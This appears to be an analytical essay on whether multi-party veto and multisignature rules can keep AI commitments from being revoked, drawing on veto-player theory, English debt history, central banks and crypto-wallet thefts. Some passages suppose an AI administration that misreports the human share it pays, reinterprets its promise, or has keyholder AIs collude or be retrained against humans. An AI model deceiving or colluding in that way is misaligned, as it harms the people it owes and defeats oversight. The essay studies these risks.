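# Veto players and multi-party consent as a barrier to revoking AI commitments

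## Promises that the promiser can withdraw alone

A commitment is a promise to act in a stated way later, even if the promiser comes to prefer otherwise. Governments make commitments to bondholders, and employers make them to pensioners. In AI governance, the word covers promises that developers make about their AI systems and promises that AI systems might one day make to people, such as a share of income or access to courts. A commitment's beneficiary is the person or group it is meant to protect. Here the beneficiaries are humans.

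Revoking a commitment means formally ending or weakening it under the rules that govern it. If the promiser can revoke alone, the promise protects people only while the promiser wants to keep it. One proposed remedy, familiar from constitutions, is to require the consent of several independent parties before anyone can revoke. Each party whose consent counts is a keyholder. Political scientists call a party that can block any change a veto player, and they have worked out when adding veto players makes a rule more stable and when it makes no difference.

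### Three things called an AI commitment

People use the phrase "AI commitment" for at least three things, which come undone in different ways.

A *trained disposition* is a tendency that a developer instils in a model through training. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a statement of values called a constitution, and OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes how developers use these texts to generate training data, inform the model's reasoning, and score its answers. This training controls the model's behaviour fairly loosely. Anthropic concedes in the preface to *Claude’s Constitution* that the model's behaviour might not always reflect the document's ideals. A developer can also train the disposition away without anyone's agreement, including the model's.

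A *developer's undertaking* is a company's public statement of what it will or will not do with its models, such as a promise to hold back a release until certain safeguards are ready. The company's directors, investors, customers and regulators can all penalize it for breaking the promise.

An *AI's own undertaking* would be a promise by an AI system that had legal or political standing and could own property, sign contracts and answer in court. This remains hypothetical. In the example used throughout, AI systems run most of the economy, and the AI administration in charge promises humans 20 percent of a resource flow every year. Humans live on their share, but they did not build the flow and do not operate it.

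### Revocation and its neighbours

A promise of this kind can stop protecting people in several ways, and only one of them is revocation.

| Term | What happens | In the 20 percent example |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Someone formally ends or weakens the commitment under its own rules | The administration uses the amendment procedure to lower the share to 12 percent |
| Release | The beneficiary gives up the claim, wholly or in part | Humans freely agree to accept 12 percent |
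| Breach | The promiser fails to perform while the terms stay in force | The terms still read 20 percent and the administration delivers 12 |
| Reinterpretation | The words stay the same and their applied meaning shifts | The administration stops counting newly built power plants as part of the flow |
| Lapse | The commitment ends by its own terms, without any decision | The promise was for fifty years, and the fifty years are over |

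A rule about who must consent to revocation does not cover breach, release or reinterpretation. A breach leaves the beneficiaries with a claim, but its value depends on the court or coalition that will enforce it. Release is harmless only if the beneficiaries could have refused it. Reinterpretation is the hardest to police. Anyone who applies a rule has to interpret it, and without an outside judge, the promiser's interpretation stands. In a changed economy, it can be difficult to tell an honest reading of "resource flow" from a self-serving one.

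### When humans can no longer reward or punish

Suppose the yearly flow is 100 units, so that the revocable promise costs the administration 20. Suppose also that humans still do work the AIs need, and that by withholding it they could make the administration lose 30 units a year. Cancelling the promise would save 20 units and lose 30, so the administration has reason to keep paying. If machines then take over the work until humans can inflict a loss of only 5, cancelling gains the administration 15 units a year.

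The administration may still keep paying, out of goodwill or because other AIs would trust it less if it stopped. But if it can cancel the promise without losing anything, the promise has no effect, because humans receive their 20 percent only when the administration would have given it to them without the promise. This conclusion requires only that the administration's preferences could change, not that a superintelligence has no reason to keep promises.

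A promiser who can withdraw alone may do so even if the promise was sincere when made. *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, by Leskelä, defines an agent's commitment ability as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. This standard of transparency is demanding because future systems may be about as opaque as human brains, and even a system that rebuilt itself to be readable might first have changed something relevant in its surroundings. Leskelä considers using a far more capable system as an arbitrator, which would check whether other AIs mean what they promise but would not punish defectors. The arbitrator could tell humans that the administration fully intends to pay, but it could not stop the administration from changing its mind in year ten. Preventing that requires something that binds the promiser more strongly to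 the promised act, which Leskelä discusses separately as a commitment mechanism. The standard example is a driver in a game of chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel.

The best-known historical case is English public debt, as analysed by the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, summarises their account. Before 1688 the Crown often manipulated or violated the terms of its loans, so lenders charged more. After the revolution of 1688–89, major changes to taxes or loan terms required Parliament's assent. North and Weingast called the new arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties had reason to keep the bargain after striking it. Parliament also funded the state, and the king faced a credible threat of removal, so Parliament could respond if the Crown ignored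 it.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic, for example, recently revoked a commitment it had made in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. The policy's core was a set of if-then commitments to apply matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In October 2024 Anthropic still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

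Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, ended that. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has, or will imminently have, a model able to speed up AI research dramatically, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen.

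Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In a post accompanying the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that its capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting a model's weights "currently not possible."

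These are serious reasons, and they show why a promiser might want an exit for more than selfish motives. According to the same post, Anthropic rejected the option of defining the still-unwritten higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, because it thought this would undermine the policy's intended spirit. In the terms used here, Anthropic chose open revocation over reinterpretation, which is better for the public because people can at least see what they have lost.

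Anthropic can change its *Responsible Scaling Policy* without the public's consent. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is eventually supposed to choose a majority of the board. The executives therefore need only the approval of the board, which is part of Anthropic itself. Version 3.2, released in April, gave the Trust a veto over the choice of external reviewers (Anthropic 2026), but in version 3.4 the Trust is still only consulted on amendments to the policy.

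*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the critic Nathan Calvin's list of complaints against Anthropic. One is that the new policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, responded with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including delaying its Mythos model. The two are partly addressing different questions, because past sacrifices are good evidence of what Anthropic's present leaders want, while Calvin's complaint is about what would constrain them if they wanted something else.

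In November 2026, the month of its stock market debut, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had already given up its pledge to pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the company's new measures as voluntary and unilateral first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until it does, Anthropic can end the pause on its own.

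### The charge of enlightened absolutism

Claude's constitution raises the same difficulty for trained dispositions. Anthropic published a revised text in January 2026, and within about a week *The Enlightened Absolutists* objected that it was not a constitution. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the text and can rewrite it, and nobody outside the company can check Anthropic if it departs from its stated principles. The essay compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who favoured religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound his successors. A company's values can likewise change after a stock market listing, a takeover or the appointment of a new chief executive.

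The essay grants that the text instructs Claude to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, including by Anthropic itself, but argues that Anthropic could retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. If so, the instruction cannot work as an independent check on the company, even if the company wrote it sincerely. McMullan and Frazier likewise note that no democratic process produced these documents and that no independent body settles disputes about their meaning.

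In a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it expects parts of its current thinking to look misguided later, perhaps deeply wrong, and intends to revise the constitution as its understanding improves. In that passage, it names no one who must consent to a revision. According to The Decoder, the company did seek comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models.

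A developer should be able to correct a model it has trained badly. Much of the constitution exists to keep humans able to do that, and a veto over every retraining could lock in a mistake. This is a fair defence of letting the developer freely revise a description of how a model should behave. The defence is much weaker for a promise to somebody, because the power to revise it freely is what the beneficiary has to fear.

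Critics have suggested modest repairs. Thezvi would have Anthropic promise to consult both Amanda Askell, a lead author of the constitution, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to announce publicly when it overrides either of them. This would make revisions visible but give no one the power to stop them. *The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes an external board of five to seven members with guaranteed access to internal deliberations and, ideally, authority to delay a deployment by 90 days. It says the enforcer need not be a government and could be an independent trust or an insurer with audit rights, but Anthropic must not be able to fire the enforcer or rewrite the contract alone.

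### Five keyholders for the 20 percent promise

The proposal at issue extends that condition to an AI's own commitment. Suppose the administration wants to cut the human share from 20 percent to 12. It must now ask five keyholders for consent: three AIs from different developers, a court, and an elected human assembly. If all five must agree, each is a veto player, and a single refusal keeps the share at 20 percent. If any four are enough, no keyholder can block the cut alone, and the administration can proceed without whichever one objects, including the assembly that represents the people who would lose.

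Whether such a rule protects the promise depends on what the keyholders want as well as how many there are. The rule permits any cut that every required party prefers to the present terms (the set of such alternatives is called the winset), so three AIs that would each gain from the savings may add very little protection.

The five keyholders also may not judge independently. The three AIs may have learned from similar data and share a fault that leads them all to consent at once. They may strike a deal among themselves at the humans' expense, or the administration may pay or threaten them. The budgets, information or physical safety of the court and the assembly may depend on the economy whose promise they guard.

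The administration may also bypass the keyholders. It can deliver 12 percent and report it as 20, redefine the flow, or let the infrastructure that carries the human share decay, all without submitting a proposal for them to vote on.

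## How veto players hold a promise in place

For now, we assume that the administration doesn't bypass its own rules, so it puts the cut to the keyholders and accepts their answer. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis introduced a theory that predicts which changes such a group would accept. He developed it to compare how easily different governments can change their policies, and it applies to a promise with little alteration.

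### Who counts as a veto player

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) says a veto player can be an individual, such as a president with a veto, or a collective body, such as a legislative chamber that decides by vote.

Tsebelis illustrates the difference with a parliament of five equal parties. If any three can pass a law, no single party can block it, and the only veto player is the parliament as a whole. If three parties form a stable coalition, each of them can block a law, which makes change harder. By the same reasoning, the five keyholders of the 20 percent promise are five veto players if all must agree, but a single collective veto player if any four are enough.

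The European Union moved from many veto players to one in 1987, when the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in the Council of Ministers. Until then, governments had in practice decided unanimously, so any one of them could block a decision. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of pieces of legislation followed the change, and the single market was complete within five years.

Suppose from here on that all five keyholders must agree.

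### What each keyholder would accept

Each party has an ideal point, the human share it would like best. In this example, the ideals are 5, 8 and 12 percent for the three AIs, 15 for the court and 25 for the human assembly. We assume that each party prefers whichever of two shares is closer to its ideal. If the status quo (the terms now in force) is q and a party's ideal is x, that party accepts any share between q and 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side. The winset is the overlap of these ranges across all the required parties.

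The AI at 12 wants a share eight points below the status quo of 20. It accepts any share less than eight points from 12, so it consents to any cut that leaves humans more than 4 percent. The AIs at 5 and 8 are further from the status quo and would accept any cut, including one to zero. The table adds the keyholders one at a time.

| Keyholder added | Cuts it would accept | Cuts that everyone so far would accept |
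|---|---|---|
| AI at 5 | Any | Any |
| AI at 8 | Any | Any |
| AI at 12 | To a share above 4 | To a share above 4 |
| Ten more AIs between 5 and 12 | At least all cuts to a share above 4 | To a share above 4 |
| Court at 15 | To a share above 10 | To a share above 10 |
| Assembly at 25 | None | None |

The administration wants to cut humans' share from 20 percent to 12, and only the assembly refuses. The court wishes humans reasonably well and thinks they should have 15 percent, but it still consents to the cut because 12 is closer to 15 than 20 is.

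The unanimity core is the set of terms that the veto players could not all agree to leave. In one dimension, it runs from the lowest ideal to the highest, because any move within that range takes somebody further from what they want. The core for the three AIs runs from 5 to 12 percent, so a promise of 20 percent lies outside it. Adding the court extends the core to 15 percent, which is still too low, but adding the assembly extends it to 25 percent, which covers the promise. If some veto players want humans to have less than 20 percent, the promise is safe from agreed revocation only when at least one other wants them to have 20 percent or more.

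The assembly cannot use its veto to get 25, or even 21, because the AIs would refuse. A veto lets its holder keep existing terms but not improve them. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) quotes a similar complaint from Livy, who wrote that the Roman tribunes had only the right to protest by veto while the other party held executive power.

### Why more AIs of the same mind add nothing

The ten extra AIs in the table are an example of absorption, in which an added veto player blocks only what the others would already block.

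Suppose the existing veto players' ideals range from a to b, and a new veto player's ideal c lies between them. Suppose also that all the existing players prefer some share y to the status quo q. A player prefers y to q exactly when its ideal lies on y's side of the midpoint, (y + q)/2. Both a and b lie on that side, so c does too, and the new player also prefers y. This holds for any such y, so the new player removes nothing from the winset, the set of shares that every veto player prefers to q. Adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, so it stays the same.

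For a cut from 20 to 6, the midpoint is 13. Every AI with an ideal between 5 and 12 is closer to 6 than to 20, so it consents, however many such AIs there are. Tsebelis proves the same rule for any number of dimensions by replacing the midpoint with a plane.

An AI at 2 would be outside the range from 5 to 12, so the others would not strictly absorb it. It still would not protect the promise, since it too would accept any cut from 20. The ideal of the most generous keyholder limits the cut. One keyholder that opposes the cut therefore protects humans more than any number of keyholders that would welcome it.

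Tsebelis warns that simply counting veto players can mislead for this reason. He claims that stability tends to rise with the number of veto players and the distance between them. But distance helps a beneficiary only if it extends the range in the right direction. AIs at 1 and 12 are much further apart than AIs at 11 and 12, but both pairs would accept the same cuts from 20.

In France, for example, the president must sign government ordinances, but this requirement adds no constraint when he belongs to the parliamentary majority. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures through Parliament as ordinary laws. Tsebelis points out that the president's formal power was the same in both situations.

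### Proposers, divided bodies and interpreters

The winset contains every change that could pass. The agenda setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the other parties, so it determines which of these changes passes and will choose the one it likes best.

If only the three AIs must agree, whichever one proposes can get its preferred share of 5, 8 or 12 percent. If the court must also consent, the AIs that prefer 5 and 8 can do no better than a share just above 10, so the possible results narrow to between about 10 and 12 percent, depending on which AI proposes. If the assembly must consent too, it makes no difference who proposes. This illustrates Tsebelis's general result that control of the agenda matters less as change becomes harder.

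So far each keyholder has had a single ideal point, but a court or an assembly has many members. On a single issue, an assembly that decides by simple majority behaves like its median member. Under a higher threshold, its cohesion matters. Suppose an assembly of nine has a median ideal of 18 and needs six votes to make a cut. If the members cluster between 17 and 19, six of them will agree to some small cut. If they are divided and the sixth-lowest ideal is 24, no cut will get six votes.

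Division within an assembly can make change easier when the assembly decides by simple majority and several issues are open at once. Different majorities may form around different packages and pass small changes that a united veto player would have blocked. Tsebelis uses this to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health plan failed in Congress and smaller changes later succeeded. The risk to the 20 percent promise would be that an assembly that would reject an open cut to 12 percent might still pass a series of small packages, each trading a little of the share for something else.

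Adding veto players makes revocation harder, but it also strengthens whoever interprets the terms, because a bad reinterpretation becomes harder to reverse. Suppose the court reads "resource flow" so narrowly that the human share falls to 12 percent in practice. Restoring it to 20 by agreement would need all five veto players to consent, and the AI at 5 would refuse. Tsebelis makes this argument about real courts: a court can read a statute as it likes within the core, because the veto players cannot agree to overrule it. He cites the European Court of Justice, which made its most important decisions when the member states had to legislate unanimously and became less prominent after they moved to qualified majorities.

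### What happens if nobody agrees

All of this assumes that the 20 percent continues even if the keyholders disagree. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, he should refer to the winset of the default outcome rather than of the status quo. The default outcome, or reversion point, is what happens if the parties fail to agree. He treats it as the same as the status quo because in legislatures it is usually the existing law, but for a promise the two can be very different.

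If the same five keyholders have the same ideals and the same unanimity rule, but the promise expires every year unless all five renew it, the reversion point becomes zero. The AI whose ideal is 5 percent refuses to renew, because 20 percent is fifteen points from its ideal and zero is only five points away. The AI at 8 percent also refuses, because zero is closer to its ideal too. Either of them can end the promise alone, and the assembly's veto can't save it because there is no proposal to block.

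The keyholders might still agree on a smaller share. Starting from zero, each accepts any share up to twice its ideal, so the AI whose ideal is 5 percent will go no higher than 10. If the assembly makes the proposal, humans get just under 10 percent. If that AI makes it, they get 5. Under renewal the least generous keyholder sets the ceiling, so adding a keyholder can lower it but never raise it. An AI with an ideal of 2 percent, which was harmless when the promise ran by default, would now cap the human share at 4 percent.

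Absences can also make the promise harder to renew. If renewal needs an absolute majority of an assembly's members and a third of them are absent, more than three quarters of those present must vote in favour.

Some countries deal with a deadlocked budget by repeating last year's amounts, which Tsebelis gives as a case where everyone can identify the status quo in advance. Applied to the 20 percent promise, this rule would let the AIs reduce the human share of a growing flow just by declining to agree on anything new. If the flow grew from 100 units to 200, repeating last year's payment of 20 units would give humans only 10 percent. To protect the share, the default has to be 20 percent of the current flow and continue without anyone's consent.

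### England after 1688

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, test the claim that vetoes make promises credible by comparing the Crown's borrowing before and after Parliament gained its veto over loan terms. Before the veto, the Crown repeatedly broke its terms. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown lowered the rate to 8 percent on its own authority, and it did not repay the lenders until 1628.

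Once Parliament had its veto, government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, about 40 percent of national product. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. Since a borrower who wants far more money would normally have to pay a higher rate, North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see much less risk of default.

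This is good evidence that English promises became more credible, but weaker evidence that the veto was the cause, because much else changed in the same years. Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on particular loans, judges gained protection from dismissal by the king, and the new Bank of England gave lenders a way to cut off a government that stopped paying. Parliament had also shown that it could remove a king. Several years after the settlement, the first large loans, in 1693 and 1694, still carried 14 percent interest. North and Weingast attribute the later fall in rates to lenders' growing experience of the new institutions, which is plausible, but it means the formal veto did not reassure lenders straight away.

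Reputation alone had not been enough to protect lenders. Medieval rulers mostly honoured their debts because they wanted to borrow again, and several of the major repudiations came when rulers found a new and more plentiful source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. If machines took over humans' work, humans would be in a similar position to those earlier lenders.

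The political scientist David Stasavage has replied to North and Weingast that it matters whose interests the veto players represent. A Parliament run by landowners who held no government debt but paid the taxes that serviced it might have used the same formal powers to approve a default. North and Weingast's argument partly depends on this point, since they say the veto worked because Parliament represented wealth holders. Their history also shows how a ruler could change whom Parliament represented. In the 1680s the Crown issued new charters to many boroughs, and of the 104 members those boroughs then returned, only one was an opposition Whig. A veto held by that Parliament would have protected very few of the king's opponents.

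In the 20 percent example, the assembly at 25, whose members live on the promised share, corresponds to the Parliament of the 1690s. North and Weingast's explanation has no counterpart for a fourth AI that would gain from the cut. Their case supports giving a veto to people who would lose from revocation, but offers little support for adding veto holders who would not.

### Central banks

Monetary policy offers a way to test, across many countries, whether veto players hold a promise in place. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break its word, for example before an election. One remedy is to hand control of monetary policy to an independent central bank. But a government that can pass a law making the bank independent may also be able to override it or replace its governor.

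Keefer and Stasavage (1998), in *When does delegation improve credibility?*, argue that checks and balances add credibility because they stop any single actor from overriding the central bank. If parties with different aims must agree to override it, they may fail to agree, and the bank's decision stands. Keefer and Stasavage predicted that the gain in credibility would be greatest where political instability was moderate and polarization high, and found support for this in data from developed and developing countries. Polarization matters, as absorption does, because parties that want the same thing can override the bank as easily as one party could.

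Keefer and Stasavage's later article, *The limits of delegation* (2003), distinguishes credibility from policy stability. It argues that whether multiple veto players make a promise more credible depends on how uncertain people are about where the status quo lies, which veto player controls the agenda, and whether the veto players have delegated the decision to an independent agency. They found that when there were several political veto players, delegation was more likely to improve credibility and politicians were less likely to replace central bank governors.

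The result about governors is especially useful because it concerns what politicians did, not only what investors believed. It suggests that an independent trustee who paid out the human share would need veto players to protect it, or the administration could appoint a more obliging trustee. The point about uncertainty favours a promise with a number in it, because "20 percent" is clearer than "adequate support", although people may still disagree about what the 20 percent is a share of.

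Vetoes help some kinds of promises more than others. Keefer and Stasavage (2002), in *Checks and balances, private information, and the credibility of monetary commitments*, argue that multiple veto players should matter for central bank independence but not for exchange-rate pegs, in which a government promises to hold its currency at a stated value. How well either works also depends on what the public can observe.

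These are comparisons between countries that differ in many ways besides their number of veto players, so they cannot settle what would happen if a particular country added one. Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein (2010), in *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, also dispute the common view that veto players make policy more credible but less adaptable. They use the theory of repeated games to argue that some countries may have more of both qualities. If they are right, both the number of parties and how they deal with each other over time matter.

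### Finding out what keyholders want

The worked example was easy because it assigned each party an ideal point, but the ideal points of real keyholders are not given. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) reviews the research and finds three recurring difficulties: identifying the veto players, measuring what they want, and deciding whether different kinds of veto player are comparable.

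Measurement is the most serious of these for a promise. Researchers cannot observe preferences directly, so they often infer them from the behaviour they are trying to explain. A keyholder that has refused every cut so far may be firmly opposed, or it may not yet have been offered a cut it likes, and its record would look the same in both cases until someone offered such a cut.

Ganghof applies this criticism to Tsebelis's own statistical test. Tsebelis studied labour laws in European democracies and found that governments whose veto players were further apart passed fewer significant ones. The effect was modest, with the most ideologically diverse government passing about one law fewer, on average, than a single-party government. The result would not have been statistically significant without four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Tsebelis also had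 to rely largely on experts' ratings of parties on a general left–right scale. Ganghof doubts that anyone would have rejected the theory if a test with such crude measures had failed, so he doubts that passing the test confirms it.

He also shows that parties can share a goal and still disagree about policy. German politicians and constitutional judges both accept the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But politicians also worry about budgets and elections, and they almost always prefer unequal taxes. The judges have to consider what is legally defensible, and they may insist on equal taxes. An observer who knew only the shared principle would have expected the court's veto to make no difference, but the court became a crucial veto player. Someone choosing AI keyholders by their stated values could similarly overestimate or underestimate how much they would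 disagree in practice.

A keyholder may also have reasons to consent or refuse that are unrelated to the terms. Ganghof represents these with a sacrifice ratio, which is how far a party will move from its ideal, divided by how far the status quo is from that ideal. In the worked example every ratio is one. The court's ideal is 15 percent and the status quo is five points away, so it accepts anything less than five points from 15. If helping the administration lost the court public standing and its ratio fell to 0.6, it would refuse any cut below 12. If the assembly depended on the administration's goodwill and its ratio rose to 2, it would accept a cut to 15, even though it wants humans to have 25.

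Ganghof's criticism also applies to the credibility argument itself. He notes that if every veto player wanted exactly what the central bank wanted, their number should make no difference to inflation. The same objection applies to the claim that many veto players reassure investors. Anyone who infers that a promise is credible from the number of consents needed to revoke it also needs an assumption about what the keyholders want, and some reason to believe it.

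### Assumptions that AIs may break

Tsebelis's predictions assume fixed preferences, which is a reasonable simplification for a parliament between elections, but a developer can retrain an AI. Suppose the protective keyholder is an AI with an ideal of 22 and there is no human assembly. While it keeps that ideal, nobody can cut the share. If its developer retrains it to 12, it and the three other AIs will accept any cut that leaves the share above 4, even though the list of keyholders has not changed. An opposed keyholder is therefore only as reliable as the barriers that stop others from changing its preferences. An outside event or a shared error could also change several keyholders' minds together.

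The theory also takes the list of players as given. AIs might split, merge or run as many copies, so it may be unclear whether two of them are separate parties. If every party must consent, extra copies cannot weaken the protection, but they might swing a majority vote. Removing a veto player is more dangerous. The court and the three AIs could agree on no change while the assembly held a veto, but if it were removed, they would accept any cut to a share above 10.

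Tsebelis also assumes that parties weigh every issue equally. Ganghof observes that without this assumption, even many veto players could easily agree on change, because each might care about a different part of the deal. An assembly that refuses a 12 percent share on its own might accept it if the deal also included better access to the courts. Whether that is a fair bargain or a loss depends on how freely the assembly could have refused.

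Finally, the model assumes that the parties cannot offer each other anything in exchange for consent. Tsebelis accepts that such exchanges happen, but he leaves them out because including them would "make almost all possible outcomes acceptable." The assembly at 25 blocks every cut in the table only if nobody can offer it, or its voting members, something they value more than the share they would give up.

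## Multisignature control and what it can secure

The veto-player model assumes that nobody can change the terms without the required consents. That condition has to be enforced, and cryptography can enforce it for some acts. Under a k-of-n threshold rule, any k of the n keyholders can authorise an act, but fewer cannot. The five keyholders of the 20 percent promise have so far worked under a 5-of-5 rule.

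### Two ways to require several keys

The simpler way is to give each keyholder their own private key. To approve a message such as "lower the human share to 12 percent", a keyholder uses the key to compute a signature for that message. Nobody can practically forge the signature without the key, but anyone can check it against a matching public key. A program counts the valid signatures from the keyholders on its list and carries out the action once it has the required number, k. Cryptocurrency owners guard their funds this way and call it a multisignature wallet, or multisig.

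The other way is to split a single key into shares. The method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) relies on the fact that k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, and fewer points are not enough. For example, two points determine a straight line and three determine a quadratic.

Suppose any three of five keyholders should be able to recover the secret number 42. The person setting up the scheme picks a quadratic that equals 42 at zero and whose other two coefficients are random, such as q(x) = 42 + 10x + 3x². Each keyholder receives one point on the curve. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 101, the shares for x = 1 to 5 are 55, 74, 99, 29 and 66. The first three keyholders can recover the secret because every quadratic satisfies q(0) = 3q(1)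 − 3q(2) + q(3), which here gives 165 − 222 + 99 = 42. Any other three can use a similar formula.

The first two keyholders learn nothing about the secret by pooling their shares. If the third share is 99, the secret is 42. If it is 100, the secret is 43, and so on through all 101 possibilities, which are equally likely. More computing power would not help them, which is reassuring if the keyholders are advanced AIs. However, the system that the secret unlocks may still be breakable.

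Padlocks can also require several people to act together, but this can take an impractical number of locks and keys. According to Shamir, a cabinet that opens only when at least six of eleven scientists are present needs at least 462 locks, with 252 keys for each scientist.

The two methods differ in what the keyholders give away when they consent. With separate signatures, each keyholder approves one message, and the signatures show who approved it. With a split key, the keyholders consent by combining their pieces to rebuild the key, and whoever holds the rebuilt key can sign anything. Three keyholders who meant to allow a cut to 12 percent would also have let that person cut the share to zero. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, a machine rebuilds the key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key, so the executives have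 to trust the machine.

Newer schemes, called threshold signatures, avoid rebuilding the key. According to THORChain, a network for swapping cryptocurrencies, participants exchange encrypted information over several rounds to produce a valid signature without ever assembling the full key in one place. The joint signature can look exactly like a single person's, as Blockchain Commons explains of the FROST scheme. The public then cannot tell from it which keyholders consented, so separate signatures are better in this respect for a promise to the public.

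Threshold signatures are also harder to get right. THORChain lost about $10 million to an attack on its signing process that combined three minor weaknesses. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed a flaw that let one dishonest participant secretly raise the threshold, which could leave the group unable to produce valid signatures. The firm found the flaw while reviewing software from Chainflip, another swapping service. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* reports that Chainflip later lost about $12 million in a transaction signed with its shared key. Using that key was supposed to require 100 of 150 participants. Chainflip said it had identified how the key leaked but did not publish its findings.

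### Theft and deadlock

A threshold of k keys has to guard against two opposite failures. One is wrongful authorisation, in which an attacker obtains k keys and uses them. The other is deadlock, in which so many keys are lost or out of reach that the honest keyholders cannot assemble k.

Suppose an attacker obtains each of five keys with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Suppose also that each key is unavailable with probability 0.1, again independently. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the attacker needs three, four or five keys, and the probability of that is

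10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856.

Deadlock under the same rule also takes at least three failures, because two missing keys still leave three. Its probability is therefore the same. Other thresholds make one of these outcomes less likely and the other more likely.

| Rule | Wrongful authorisation | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 0.40951 | 0.00001 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.08146 | 0.00046 |
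| 3-of-5 | 0.00856 | 0.00856 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00046 | 0.08146 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.40951 |

Shamir recommends setting n at 2k − 1, as in 3-of-5, because the key then survives the loss of nearly half the shares and stays secret even if an attacker sees nearly half. That makes sense when both failures are equally bad, but for a promise they usually aren't. If the keyholders deadlock over a revocation, the 20 percent stays in force, so a 5-of-5 rule does the beneficiaries little harm unless they need the terms changed. If each yearly payment needed signatures, a deadlock would leave humans unpaid, and a 5-of-5 rule would stop the payment in about two years out of five. The promise should therefore require many signatures to cancel but few or none to pay.

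The table covers only stolen keys. The three AIs and the court would sign the cut to 12 percent, so it would pass under 3-of-5 or 4-of-5 without any theft.

### How real multisignature systems failed

The calculation also assumes that each key belongs to a separate party. In March 2022, the operators of the Ronin bridge learned that this was not true of their keys. Ronin is a blockchain, or shared public ledger, built for the game *Axie Infinity*. Its bridge held coins from the Ethereum network while players used matching tokens on Ronin. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. Thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar-linked coin, worth more than $600 million in total.

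According to *Back to Building*, Ronin's post-mortem, the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. The thieves got into its systems through one employee, which gave them four signatures. The fifth came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation that in November 2021 had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. A rule that seemed to require several organisations' consent had come to depend on one company's security.

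Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed the theft for six days, until a user tried and failed to withdraw funds. Sky Mavis then said it would require eight of nine signatures. Under that rule, the thieves would have needed three more signatures than they had, but any two absent validators could halt every withdrawal.

In 2025, attackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit by deceiving its authorized signers, in what Fortune (2026) describes as the largest crypto attack in history. At least three signers approved what looked like a routine internal transfer but, as NCC Group explains, it gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers were using a web interface made by the company Safe. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators traced the deception to malicious code that the attackers inserted through a Safe developer's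 computer.

A signature proves that someone used a key to approve certain data, not that the keyholder understood the data. If all five keyholders of the 20 percent promise relied on summaries from the administration, those summaries might describe a cut to 12 percent as an update to accounting software.

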